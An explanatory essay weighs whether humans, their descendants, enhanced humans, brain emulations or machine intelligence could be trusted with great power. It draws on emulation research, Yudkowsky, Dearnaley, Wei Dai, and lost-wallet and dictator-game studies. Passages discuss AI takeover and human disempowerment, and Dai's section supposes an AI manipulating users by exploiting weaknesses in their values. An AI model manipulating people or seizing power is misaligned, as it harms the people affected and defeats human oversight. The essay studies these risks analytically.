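# Can Humans and Their Successors, Including Emulated Humans, Be Trusted with Power?

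## What is being asked, and what an emulated human would be

Whether humans, or minds copied from human brains, could safely hold very great power is an old question in ethics and political theory that research on artificial intelligence has made more urgent. Many people fear that machine intelligence, meaning artificial intelligence that is not a copy of any human brain, will gain control over the world without sharing human values. They often assume that a human in the same position would be comparatively safe, because a human would already have human values.

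That thought confuses having human desires with being aligned with other people. Human desires include wanting food, comfort, status, and safety for one's children, while being aligned with other people means caring about what they want and how they fare, for their own sake. Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, an essay on how a society should treat copied minds, gives the example of Joseph Stalin, who had ordinary human desires and was a disaster for the people he ruled. Dearnaley remarks that fully wanting another person's good is rare enough among humans to have its own name, love.

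He defines an aligned agent as one that has no self-interest and wants to survive only so that it can go on helping, a standard he says even excellent parents miss. Trusting someone with power does not require that much. Caring about others comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on how much power the person has.

### Power, and three amounts of it

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power-to from power-over. A person has power-to when she can do a wide range of things, and money or a useful technology gives her more of it. She has power-over when she can get others to do what they would not otherwise have done. Power-over can be benign, as in an example Bales borrows of a basketball coach who sets the training and decides who plays where, with the team's consent and for the team's good. He reserves "domination" for illegitimate power-over, and suggests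 that one mark of illegitimacy is that the holder could use the power against the interests of the people under it. On a view he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, this ability is enough even if the holder never uses it, so anyone who accepts that view will object to a sole ruler even if the ruler is kind.

We can trust someone with power at three levels. An equal under law has the powers of an ordinary citizen and answers to the police and courts. An official under checks commands others, but elections, judges, auditors or rivals can remove her. A sole ruler answers to nobody.

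A small model shows how one person can be fit for the lowest level and unfit for the highest. Suppose a person can gain *g* by doing harm *h* to others, gives their losses a fraction *w* of the weight he gives his own, and faces a penalty *F* with probability *p*. If he weighs only these factors, he does the harm when *g* − *wh* − *pF* is positive. The figures in this table are illustrative, with *w* set at one tenth throughout.

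| Position | Gain *g* | Others' loss *h* | Expected penalty *pF* | Result | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal under law | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% of 3,000 = 1,500 | −700 | Refrains |
| Official under checks | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30% of 30,000 = 9,000 | −1,000 | Refrains |
| Sole ruler | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0 | +800,000 | Does the harm |

His character is the same in every row. With no penalty to fear, he would refrain only if he gave other people's losses at least half the weight of his own. The official's good conduct is also fragile. If the chance of punishment falls by half to 15%, the result rises to +3,500 and he takes the money.

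The model is crude. Plenty of people leave an unattended purse alone out of conscience or habit, and Dearnaley grants that all but a few percent of humans have a working conscience. The model also holds *w* fixed, though power may itself change how much people care about others. Still, a clean record as a citizen is weak evidence about how someone would rule, because under good laws selfish and generous people have reason to behave alike. Dearnaley also argues that law and police can handle people of ordinary abilities, but that someone with superhuman abilities could escape their reach. In the model's terms, enough power-to drives *p* towards zero, and someone who is legally an equal becomes something closer to a ruler.

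### The kinds of successor

In this report, a successor is whoever holds power after present-day humans. The most familiar successors are biological descendants. Each generation hands them its institutions but cannot choose their values. Successors could also be enhanced humans, whose abilities had been raised well beyond the present range by drugs, genes or implants. They could be emulated people, which are software copies of particular human brains, also called uploads or ems. They could also be machine intelligence built without copying anyone.

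The list overlaps with the routes to minds far beyond ours that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives in his book *Superintelligence*. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of the book, lists them as artificial intelligence, brain emulation, improved biological brains, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. The borders between the kinds are not sharp, so a mind derived from a human brain would not necessarily have a human character. On Bostrom's account, engineers who borrowed only a few ideas from the brain might produce something very unlike a human. A failed or partial copy might be humanlike without resembling any particular person, or might do some human tasks while being alien in other ways.

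### How an emulation would work

According to Grace, making an emulation would require scanning a brain in fine detail, translating the scans into a model, and then running the model on adequate hardware.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanning step in which technicians chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one, usually with an electron microscope. In the translation step, software traces every nerve cell through the images and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which cells connect to which. Researchers then give each cell an equation for when it fires and each connection a strength, ideally by fitting them to recordings from living brains. To run the model, they must also give it a real or simulated body, so that it can receive sights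 and sounds and produce movements.

The scan in this procedure destroys the brain. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014) describes two alternatives. In the first, tiny devices learn the behaviour of neurons one by one and take their places. In the second, a scanner precise enough to record a living brain does so without harming it. Chalmers then saw no technology for such a scanner on the horizon.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes, so it acts as the original would and for the same reasons. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can copy the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory, or report that it had none. Hardly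 anyone has ever been a sole ruler, so a simulation fitted to a person's ordinary life has no data on how that person would rule. The technical details therefore seem to matter a good deal for the question of power, though Dearnaley thinks they matter little and is willing to count a neural network trained on a person's records as an upload.

Most of the trust question can be addressed without settling whether an emulation would be conscious or would be the same person as the original, because how safe an emulated person would be depends on what that person would do. Chalmers argues that an emulation would be conscious by imagining a person's neurons being gradually replaced with devices that behave identically. The person would act the same throughout, so if the final result were not conscious, consciousness would have to vanish when one tiny part was swapped, or fade while the person swore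 that nothing had changed. He finds both implausible. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce what neurons do, and philosophers who hold that consciousness is essentially biological reject its conclusion. Chalmers is unsure whether an emulation would be the same person, and the answer could affect who holds an office. If a head of government were emulated from a non-destructive scan, both the biological person and the emulation would remember winning the election. Chalmers notes that people would naturally give the original's rights to the biological one.

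A working emulation would be a program with a stored state, and that would allow things flesh does not:

- Anyone with the file and enough hardware could copy it, so one skilled person could become thousands.
- A saved copy could be restored after an accident or an assassination. Death has ended many tyrannies, and it would no longer be a reliable limit.
- Faster hardware would speed up thought. At a thousand times human speed (an illustrative figure) an emulated person would live through nearly three years in a day.
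- An editor could add skills, or strengthen or weaken a motive. In the model above, someone with access to the file could change *w* in either direction.
- Whoever controlled the machines could stop the program and erase every copy.

Dearnaley adds that emulations could communicate at very high bandwidth and that slightly different copies could almost certainly merge again, though he gives no method for merging. The features that would strengthen emulated people would also make them vulnerable to others. Dearnaley expects torture and mind control to work far better in a virtual world than in the physical world. Depending on who held the files, an emulated person might therefore become a tyrant with unprecedented powers, or be more helpless under a tyrant than anyone has been before.

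### How far the work has got

No one has emulated a human brain or a mouse brain. The plan for emulating a human brain dates largely from 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. Zanichelli and colleagues take their definitions of simulation and emulation from it. The Blue Brain Project, an earlier attempt to build a digital rodent brain, began in 2005, and the European Union's Human Brain Project later took up related goals with about €1 billion. According to an essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025), the effort produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

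Mapping has since advanced quickly in small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first map of a roundworm to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. The next table combines their account of the maps with approximate neuron counts from *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of their report.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map |
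|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete, around ten times over |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete for both sexes |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, 0.00007% of the brain |

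The mouse sample contains about 120,000 neurons, and software has detected 523 million connections in it. In the human sample, people have fully checked only 104 neurons out of about 16,000 cells.

Simulating a brain is harder than mapping its connections, as work on the fly shows. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole fly brain, built from the connectome of a female fly. Each of its more than 127,000 neurons adds up its inputs, fires at a threshold and resets, and every neuron has the same threshold and timing. The strength of a connection is the number of contacts in the map multiplied by one constant. The team tuned that constant so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors would drive the neuron that extends its feeding tube, so this response does not independently test the model. Other predictions do, and Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, report that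 91% of 164 agreed with experiments. The model has no spontaneous activity, and it treats chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin as simple excitation. These chemicals help govern motivation and mood in people, so a human model with the same gaps would leave out much of what one would want to know about a ruler.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, and showed a virtual insect that walked, groomed and fed. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model was based on Shiu's 2024 paper, and the new part, the link to a simulated body, was still unreleased when the story ran. Shiu holds equity in Eon. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that scientists had measured the layout and number of contacts in the underlying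 brain model but assumed the rest, which either another model predicted or the modellers set with a single figure for the whole brain.

Many similar demonstrations followed the formal publication, on 3 September 2026, of a map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The nerve cord carries signals to the muscles, so modellers can now connect a brain to a virtual body more directly. Within days, hobbyists had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code where he could find it and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations lacked a complete loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber one had learned a single music track and made little use of what the fly saw.

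Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, which looks optimistic. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, estimates that the mouse wiring map alone would take about five years and $100 million, and that estimate relies on recent advances in microscopy and tracing. A human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons. Recording neural activity is further behind than mapping. Nobody has yet recorded the individual activity of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings to remain extremely difficult in mammals, so modellers of a human brain would have to infer much of its behaviour from its structure, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Schons thinks a human emulation is likely in the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*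 gives a similar timeframe. Both estimates come from people who work on the problem and want it solved. Schons began working on it partly in the hope that human-derived minds would share our values, but he now says he is less certain of that, given the speed of AI development.

### Four positions

People who ask whether humans and their successors would be safe with great power give four main answers. Some think most people are decent enough, and would become more so with security and time to think, so a powerful human or emulated human would probably treat the rest of us well. Others, including Dearnaley, think people are not aligned with one another and stay civil largely because law restrains them. Dearnaley considers uploading more dangerous than artificial intelligence. A third group thinks it is a mistake to look for good character, because safety has always come from laws and a balance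 of power in which nobody can win outright. They think the same would be true of emulated people. The last group would rather trust machine intelligence, because its makers might be able to choose its motives, whereas a copied human would already have vanity, fear and ambition.

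## The view that people are good enough to be trusted

People who hold this view argue that nearly everyone has the makings of kindness, such as sympathy and a sense of guilt, even though not everyone is kind. They also argue that these traits would survive in a person who gained great power, or in an emulation of that person. Much of the case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

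### A common brain design

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that practically every member of a species has the same complicated organs. All birds have wings, for example, though some have smoother feathers than others. His reason is that a complicated organ needs many genes working together. Suppose it needs six, and one person in ten carries each of them. Only one person in a million would have the full set, so the organ would almost never appear and natural selection could not favour it. Complicated organs therefore have to evolve one gene at a time, and each gene must become nearly universal before another that depends on it can spread.

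The brain's machinery for emotion is complex too, so on this argument no hidden group of humans has a wholly different set of emotions. Yudkowsky allows one exception, for differences between men and women where selection has pulled the sexes in opposite directions. He also cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, such as telling stories, making promises and feeling sexual jealousy, which nobody would be surprised to find in a newly discovered tribe. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides reach the same conclusion in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*. They argue that because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes every generation, the genes needed for a complex adaptation would rarely stay together unless almost everybody had them.

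People who share a common design can still differ greatly in how strongly each part works. Readers who replied to Yudkowsky pointed out that some genes are most advantageous when rare, and that evolution then keeps them in a minority indefinitely. A tendency to exploit trusting people could work that way, since it is advantageous only while most people are trusting. An exploiter would need only a weak version of an ordinary part, not a new one. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, accepts the common design but thinks compassion, vengefulness and the wish to be admired vary a good deal in strength between people. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023) he guesses that careful reflection would therefore leave people with importantly different morals, and not only in unusual cases such as sociopaths.

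### Why a good future needs human values

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing worthwhile unless it is shaped by something with a "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use when they revise their morals. He would welcome a future of strange beings with pleasures he could not understand, but he fears a dull one. A mind with nearly all human values except boredom might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might want the feeling of having helped a friend without caring whether it had helped anyone, or might make real discoveries with nobody conscious there to enjoy them. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities that would be worst to lose.

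The fragility of value is Yudkowsky's claim that a future optimised for slightly wrong values would contain almost nothing worthwhile. To illustrate how one omission could do so much damage, suppose that a future's worth is its enjoyment multiplied by its variety, and that a ruler has 100 units of effort to divide between them. An even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500. A ruler who cares nothing for variety puts everything into enjoyment and gets 100 × 0 = 0. A ruler who cares about both but favours enjoyment, splitting 60 to 40, still gets 2,400, which is 96% of the best result. If worth were the sum of the two, every split would score 100 and leaving out variety would do no harm. Fragility therefore depends on how values combine, and Yudkowsky's claim is in effect that several of them act as multipliers.

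By the same arithmetic, someone could accept fragility and still trust humans. If people have the same drives in different strengths, they resemble the ruler who splits 60 to 40. A machine intelligence whose makers had left something out would resemble the ruler who ignores variety. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith challenges this by asking why small differences between humans should stay harmless under extreme power, though he thinks a great many humans would do far better than a machine that turned the universe into paperclips.

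An emulation would seem to have these values from the start. Yudkowsky holds that the standard by which we would recognise moral improvement exists only in human brains. Nobody has written that standard down, but an engineer copying a brain would not have to. A sufficiently exact copy would tire of repetition and feel sympathy because the original did. It would have to be exact in the right places, though, because a copy that simulated brain chemistry as crudely as the fly model does might lack one of the qualities that Yudkowsky thinks a good future needs.

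Even a perfect copy would leave a problem, because the inheritance argument is mainly about what the future contains and much less about who gets to enjoy it. A human tyrant could fill the world with music, conversation and novelty for himself and his friends while shutting everyone else out. That future would be far better than one full of paperclips, but the people he excluded would have no reason to trust him.

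A defender can reply that caring about other people includes caring about what they want. If Ann wants Ben to have what Ben wants, she does not need to share his tastes, and giving her more power gets him more of what he likes. Her mistakes about his tastes need not be disastrous, because she can ask him. This seems to me the best reply, and the case for trusting people then depends on how common that kind of caring is and how well it lasts.

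### The psychopath's pill

Psychopaths, who feel little or no concern for others, look like the plainest exceptions. Yudkowsky discusses them in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), starting with ordinary moral mistakes. He thinks a person's morality is what their convictions would become with better information and reasoning, so people can be wrong about their own morality. In his example, Bob believes that abortion is wrong. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of, or his religious upbringing may be swaying his judgement in a way he would reject if he noticed it. When Bob argues with someone who thinks abortion is right, they can both be trying to answer the same question, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

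Yudkowsky then imagines a pill that would give a psychopath the normal ability to care about others. If the psychopath would choose to take it once he was fully informed, he shares a moral frame with the rest of us, because something is wrong with him by standards he would accept himself. Yudkowsky says he would take such a pill if brain damage had removed his own concern for people. He grants that some psychopaths might refuse, but he still thinks it extreme to tell any human being that there is nothing to argue about.

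Some of his readers were unconvinced. One suspected that many ordinary people would take the opposite pill and become psychopaths if the social consequences were minor. Another pointed out that there is no clear division between psychopaths and everyone else. Nobody can settle the disagreement by experiment because neither pill exists.

Even if every psychopath would take the pill, that would tell us little about whether people can be trusted with power. A psychopath who would take it is still dangerous until he does, and one who rules alone decides whether anyone may offer it to him. Editing an emulation could work like the pill, but somebody would still have to persuade or compel the person to accept the change.

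### Decency or self-interest

In the discussion that followed Carlsmith's essay, Byrnes and Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and its economic effects, argued about why people mostly get along. Barnett reasoned that if adding powerful beings with different values to the world made each of us worse off, then ordinary births should too, because every newcomer has their own aims and reduces everyone else's share of influence. He thinks that births on the whole make us better off, because more people bring more invention and trade. He therefore doubted that sharing the world with AIs would be bad for us merely because their values differed from ours.

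Byrnes replied that newcomers are mostly harmless because most people care about one another, and about what others want, for its own sake. He estimated that about 1% treat every relationship as a transaction, cooperating and telling the truth while it benefits them and betraying people when it no longer does. Byrnes thinks that 1% already does serious damage, and he shuddered at the thought of a population where 90% were like that. Colleagues and business partners rely on one another to behave with some integrity when nobody is watching. Even fraud depends on this, he noted, because swindlers need people who are used to trusting others.

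Barnett accepted that people are a little altruistic but doubted that this explains much. He quoted Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher and the baker. An entirely selfish baker would still sell bread. He would also have reason to keep his word, because lies tend to come out and customers remember them, and to support laws against fraud, because he does not want to be cheated himself. Barnett supposed that if everyone became purely selfish, charitable giving might fall from 3% of GDP to nothing, but people would still have to trade and obey the law to eat.

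In the earlier model of temptation, Byrnes attributes good behaviour mostly to *w*, the weight people give to others' losses, and Barnett attributes it mostly to *pF*, the expected penalty. Either would make a town peaceful, so a peaceful town is not evidence for one over the other. The two explanations imply different behaviour when there is no chance of punishment. Barnett granted that fraud might benefit someone who was certain of getting away with it, so his account gives no reason to trust a sole ruler. Byrnes's account gives some reason, but he did not conclude that a sole ruler could be trusted. He thought it at least possible that one person who became dictator of the universe would create a future that another person hated as much as a universe of paperclips.

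### Lost wallets

Researchers can partly carry out that test by watching people who have little to fear. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had assistants hand in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each assistant told an employee at the counter of a bank, museum, post office, hotel, police station or similar place that he had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and hurried off. Each wallet was a transparent card case holding a grocery list, a key and three business cards with the owner's name and email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The team then waited up to 100 days to see whether anyone emailed the owner.

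Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. Money raised the reporting rate in 38 of the 40 countries. The team also tried a larger sum in the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland. They asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to forecast the American results.

| Money in the wallet | Reported (three countries together) | Public's forecast (US) | Economists' forecast (US) |
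|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

The public expected honesty to fall as the sum of money grew, but it rose. "We mistakenly assume that our fellow human beings are selfish," Alain Cohn told the University of Zurich's news service.

Fear of getting caught does not seem to explain the result. Security cameras, the presence of other people and differences in lost-property laws between American states did not meaningfully change the effect of money. When the team collected a sample of the reported wallets, more than 98% of the money was still there, so employees were not generally returning wallets and keeping the cash. These findings support Byrnes's view, at least for sums below $100.

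The team also varied whether the wallet held a key, which is useful only to the owner. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key than one with the same money and no key, so some of them must have been thinking of the owner. Surveys suggested another motive. Respondents said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing when it held more money, but the key made no reliable difference to that feeling. Cohn and colleagues conclude that profiting from dishonesty damages people's self-image, and that this damage can grow faster than the profit.

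The earlier model has no term for the reluctance to feel like a thief, and it probably should. Adding one would make ordinary people look safer, but it might not make rulers look much safer. The wallets held at most $94.15, and nobody knows whether the reluctance keeps growing when someone could take over a country. The reluctance also seems to depend on taking something that belongs to someone else, so it might not restrain a ruler who jails his critics, or one who passes a law making their land his before he takes it.

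Honesty also varied widely between countries. Average reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76%, and national wealth explained little of the gap. Some of the gap may reflect the study's reliance on email. China had the lowest rate, with employees reporting only 7% of wallets without money, but many people there seldom use email. To take account of local norms, Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) put a code for the messaging app WeChat on 660 moneyless wallets in Shanghai and Beijing, and finders tried to contact the owner in 59.3% of cases. They warn against comparing the two rates directly because the designs differed. Cohn and colleagues found higher rates in countries with inclusive political institutions and with moral norms that extend beyond a person's own group. If those conditions help to produce decency, a person taken out of them, or given the power to abolish them, might become less decent.

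### Dividing money with strangers

In a dictator game, an experimenter gives one player some money, and that player decides how much, if any, to pass to a stranger, who has no say. A purely selfish player would keep it all. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled the results of more than a hundred such experiments and found that 64% of dictators gave something. The average gift across all dictators was 28.3% of the money, so those who gave handed over about 44% on average, close to an equal split. The other 36% kept everything, so a country that chose its sole ruler at random from these players would have more than one chance in three of getting someone who had given nothing.

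Some versions of the game also let the dictator take money from the other player. Engel found that this option had no statistically significant effect, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed the data and found that it substantially reduced giving. The rest of Engel's analysis held up, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of attempts to reproduce published research. Perhaps some players give because keeping everything is the meanest thing they can do in the ordinary game, and it looks less mean when they can also take, as rulers always can.

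The ultimatum game adds a check on the player who proposes a split, because if the other player rejects it, neither gets anything. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offered 40% on average and that the other players rejected 16% of offers. Anyone who rejects a positive offer gives up money to punish what he sees as unfairness, so a sense of fairness can protect people as well as make them generous. Comparing the two games is crude, since the players and settings differed, but it suggests that people would share a substantial amount without any threat of rejection and more with one. Byrnes and Barnett would then each have part of the explanation, and a sole ruler, whose subjects cannot refuse his offers, would be free of a pressure that makes ordinary people fairer.

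These games involve small sums and end quickly. The dictator usually decides once, about a stranger who will never depend on him again, under rules that an experimenter set and can enforce. He has no rivals to fear, no followers to reward and no past crimes to hide. Unlike people who hold real power, he also has no time to get used to it.

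## The view that people are not aligned with one another

Experiments with wallets and small sums of money test whether people care at all about strangers. Roger Dearnaley grants that nearly everyone does, but argues in *3. Uploading* that ordinary decency is far from enough to trust an emulated person with the powers they might acquire.

### Autocrats, locks and parents

Dearnaley starts with history, writing that very few autocrats have been anything like aligned with the well-being of their citizens. He allows that autocrats may be a biased sample. They almost certainly are, because people who will hurt others to gain power are more likely to get it. If, for illustration, 3 in 100 people are ruthless and each is 50 times as likely as anyone else to become an autocrat, there would be 150 ruthless autocrats for every 97 others. About 61% of autocrats would then be ruthless, compared with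 3% of the population.

How much the bias weakens his case depends on how the first powerful emulated people gain power. The record of autocrats would be a poor guide to their behavior if a lottery chose them, but a fairly good one if they won a race to enhance themselves, because the sort of person who becomes an autocrat might also win that race.

Dearnaley next argues that societies need locks and police, which nobody would have invented if humans were aligned. But the need for locks shows only that some people steal. If one person in a hundred would burgle a house, the other ninety-nine have good reason to buy locks. Dearnaley also complains that police in most places solve shockingly few crimes less serious than murder, which partly weakens his argument. If thieves usually get away with it and most people still do not steal, something besides fear of the police must be holding them back.

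The use of locks is better evidence about groups than about typical individuals. If each of 100 people has an independent 1% chance of being dangerous (again an illustrative figure), the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anyone planning to emulate a hundred people should therefore expect at least one dangerous person among them, and would need to know whether the others could stop that person.

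Nobody, not even a devoted parent, is as selfless as Dearnaley's definition of alignment requires, and he thinks an agent who met it would be more like an angel than a saint. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025), he argues that natural selection does not produce creatures that serve unrelated creatures and neglect themselves entirely, because they would tend to leave fewer descendants than their rivals. On his account, a person wants all the money in every bank vault in town, but has also inherited the compromises that let people live together, including the knowledge that others will punish a thief.

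This explains why a whole species of angels would not evolve. An occasional individual could still come close, and people do sometimes die for strangers. But nobody has a reliable way to identify such a person beforehand, and Dearnaley thinks that even the best people are not aligned in his sense.

The last premise is that a faithful copy has the original's motives, so an emulated person would want security and standing, and would resent being a second-class citizen. It follows that emulated people would not be aligned with biological humans or with emulations of other people.

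### Why he fears emulation more than machine intelligence

Dearnaley expects emulated people to compete. He imagines someone who uploads early and raises his IQ to 1,000, then finds that a person with Stalin's morals has reached 10,000. IQ scores are not defined at such levels, so the numbers only stand for a very large gap. Dearnaley thinks the less intelligent upload would be doomed without aligned machine intelligence to protect him, and that a winner with the morals of one of the less ethical technology billionaires would also be bad for everyone else.

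He thinks good intentions would not solve the problem, because even a very moral person with superhuman powers of persuasion over everyone around them could turn into "a micromanaging prescriptive autocrat", sure of what was good for others and able to make them agree. Most emulated people would be among the losers, so being emulated would not in itself protect anyone.

Dearnaley thinks aligned machine intelligence is the only solution to the problem of uploading people. Some writers on the forum LessWrong had suggested the reverse, that emulating humans soon enough was the only way to align machine intelligence. He thinks building a selfless machine would be very hard, but making an emulated person selfless would be harder, and somebody would then have to persuade every emulated person to accept the change.

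One of his readers disputed the technical part, arguing that neuroscientists already know a good deal about brains and that researchers who could inspect and alter every part of an emulation might find it easier to align than an unfamiliar artificial network. The reader admitted that this meant experimenting on an enslaved mind, and would accept it only if humanity's survival were at stake. Nobody has a human emulation to work on, so neither this claim nor Dearnaley's claim that an emulation would be harder to align has been tested.

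He concludes that emulation without aligned machine intelligence is more likely to end badly than machine intelligence without emulation. The premises about autocrats, locks and parents are not enough to establish this, because they show only that emulated people would be unaligned, and a machine might be unaligned too. He also needs the claim that engineers are more likely to succeed in aligning a machine than in aligning a person.

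### People outside familiar conditions

Dearnaley worries about the character people already have, while Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, worries that it might not hold up in conditions they have never experienced. He raised the problem around 2018 in posts listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page.

Dai compares human values to machine learning programs. A program trained on one range of cases often fails on cases outside it, which researchers call distributional shift. Someone can also search for inputs that make the program fail, called adversarial examples. One example is a photograph that the program mislabels after changes too small for a person to see. Dai sees no reason to think that human values are free of such weaknesses, since evolution and upbringing also shaped them on a narrow range of cases. He suspects that people behave sensibly only within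 a small region of possible situations, and that much of their behaviour outside it would be bad.

Someone could leave that region in several ways. They might gain power faster than they developed morally. New inventions, such as a far stronger version of social media, might appeal irresistibly to one part of their motives. They might also meet an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. An AI could cause any of this without being hostile. If it searched widely for whatever its user would like most, it could easily find something that exploited a weakness in the user.

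Dai thinks deliberate manipulation would be easier than defending against it. A manipulator can test a method by checking whether it changed the target's mind, but a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how. People with simple, fixed aims could protect themselves by refusing to listen to anyone, but people who are unsure of their values need to hear arguments and so remain exposed. Dai warns in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that a defence may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, and that this could take decades.

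He asks readers to imagine a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have evolved by accident, to show how quickly familiar judgement stops giving clear answers. May the player switch it off? Does it matter whether the player saves the game first, intends to resume it, or has an identical copy running on the same machine? Leaving the game on is not a safe default, because it could waste resources that might do far more good elsewhere. An emulated person would face similar questions about himself as soon as he had a saved copy or a duplicate.

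Another researcher replied that people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange, so the comparison with machine learning is weaker than it looks. People have also reasoned well in surroundings very different from those they evolved in. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but said both can be wrong in the same direction, as when somebody badly wants a conclusion to be true. He suggested Nazism and cults as cases in which people with ordinary powers of persuasion got past both checks in others. These cases show that the weakness exists but not how large it is, and Dai has said he would like to see empirical evidence on that.

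Another objection was that the danger comes from reflection, and that instinct protects against it. Someone might reason his way to a grand theory that killing a class of people would bring about a golden age, and be stopped only by a gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong. Dai replied that gut feelings don't help in cases like the computer game, though he came to think that instinct and reasoning each guard against the other's mistakes.

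Dai thinks careful reasoning may eventually lead people to correct judgements if they have enough time and can discuss things with friendly humans, though perhaps only the few who are especially good at it. A sole ruler might have nobody who dared to disagree with him. An emulated person running a thousand times faster than everyone else would experience a ten-minute wait for an answer as nearly a week. People who are certain they would rule well, or think well alone for a million years, formed that confidence in ordinary life, so Dai's argument gives them reason to distrust it.

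Dai has suggested that emulated people could be safer than biological people if they lived in a familiar, supportive virtual environment, with other people for company and out of reach of powerful manipulators. On his view, a person's surroundings may affect their trustworthiness as much as their character does, and emulation could make those surroundings much better or much worse.

### Which standard of trust

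Dearnaley shows convincingly that people are not angels, but a person can fall well short of that and still treat others well. In the earlier model of temptation, a sole ruler with no penalty to fear did no harm if he gave other people's losses at least half the weight of his own. Most parents fail Dearnaley's test, but they probably give well over half weight to the losses of their own children, who are almost wholly in their power. The dictator games suggest that many people would not give even half weight to the losses of strangers.

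The bar may be lower still if the alternative is a machine that kills everyone. Dearnaley himself says that humans are generally not as badly misaligned as a machine built to maximize paperclips. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose a good future scores 100, extinction 0 and life under a human tyrant 20. Suppose too that emulation would lead to a good ruler 10% of the time and a tyrant otherwise, and that an unaligned machine would kill everyone. Emulation then scores 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 on average. If engineers have a 20% chance of aligning a machine, machine intelligence scores 0.2 × 100 = 20.

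| | Chance of ending badly | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation | 90% | 28 |
| Machine intelligence | 80% | 20 |

Emulation is more likely than machine intelligence to end badly, as Dearnaley claims, but it still has the higher expected value. This reverses if engineers have more than a 28% chance of success, or if tyranny is worse than extinction. With tyranny valued at −20, emulation averages −8, which is worse than machine intelligence however poor the engineers' chances are. Dearnaley's warnings about torture and mind control in virtual worlds therefore support his case more than his point that people are not angels.

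The argument also has little bearing on shared power. Nobody in the model's table had an angel's character, and the citizen and the official behaved well anyway because other people could punish them. Someone could accept everything Dearnaley says about human motives and conclude only that no one should rule alone.

Dearnaley replies that law cannot restrain people of superhuman ability. Once IQs in a society differ by more than "maybe a factor of two or three", he thinks, the cleverest will take massive advantage of the rest. He sees only one practical remedy, a legal system run by an aligned machine intelligence at least twice as smart as the smartest emulated person. His threshold is a guess. People with IQs of 70 and 140 already live under the same laws, and the cleverest do not run everything, partly because courts and armies are made up of many people working together. It is much less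 clear that such institutions could restrain someone who thought a thousand times faster than any judge.

Dearnaley's remedy also depends on the people he distrusts, because if humans are not aligned with one another, whoever builds the machine might align it with himself. In the 2025 essay he answers that the machine should count every member of society equally, because that is how fairness works in a social species. A reader objected that evolved morality favours one's own tribe, and that concern for everyone is a late and unusual development. Whichever of them is right, the machine's builders might not follow a rule about whom it should serve.

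In the same essay, Dearnaley concedes that people can usually form alliances with humans or humanlike agents of similar ability, but argues that this fails once one side is far more capable, because the stronger side can then manipulate the weaker. Dearnaley thinks the best the weaker side could hope for is to be kept like domesticated animals.

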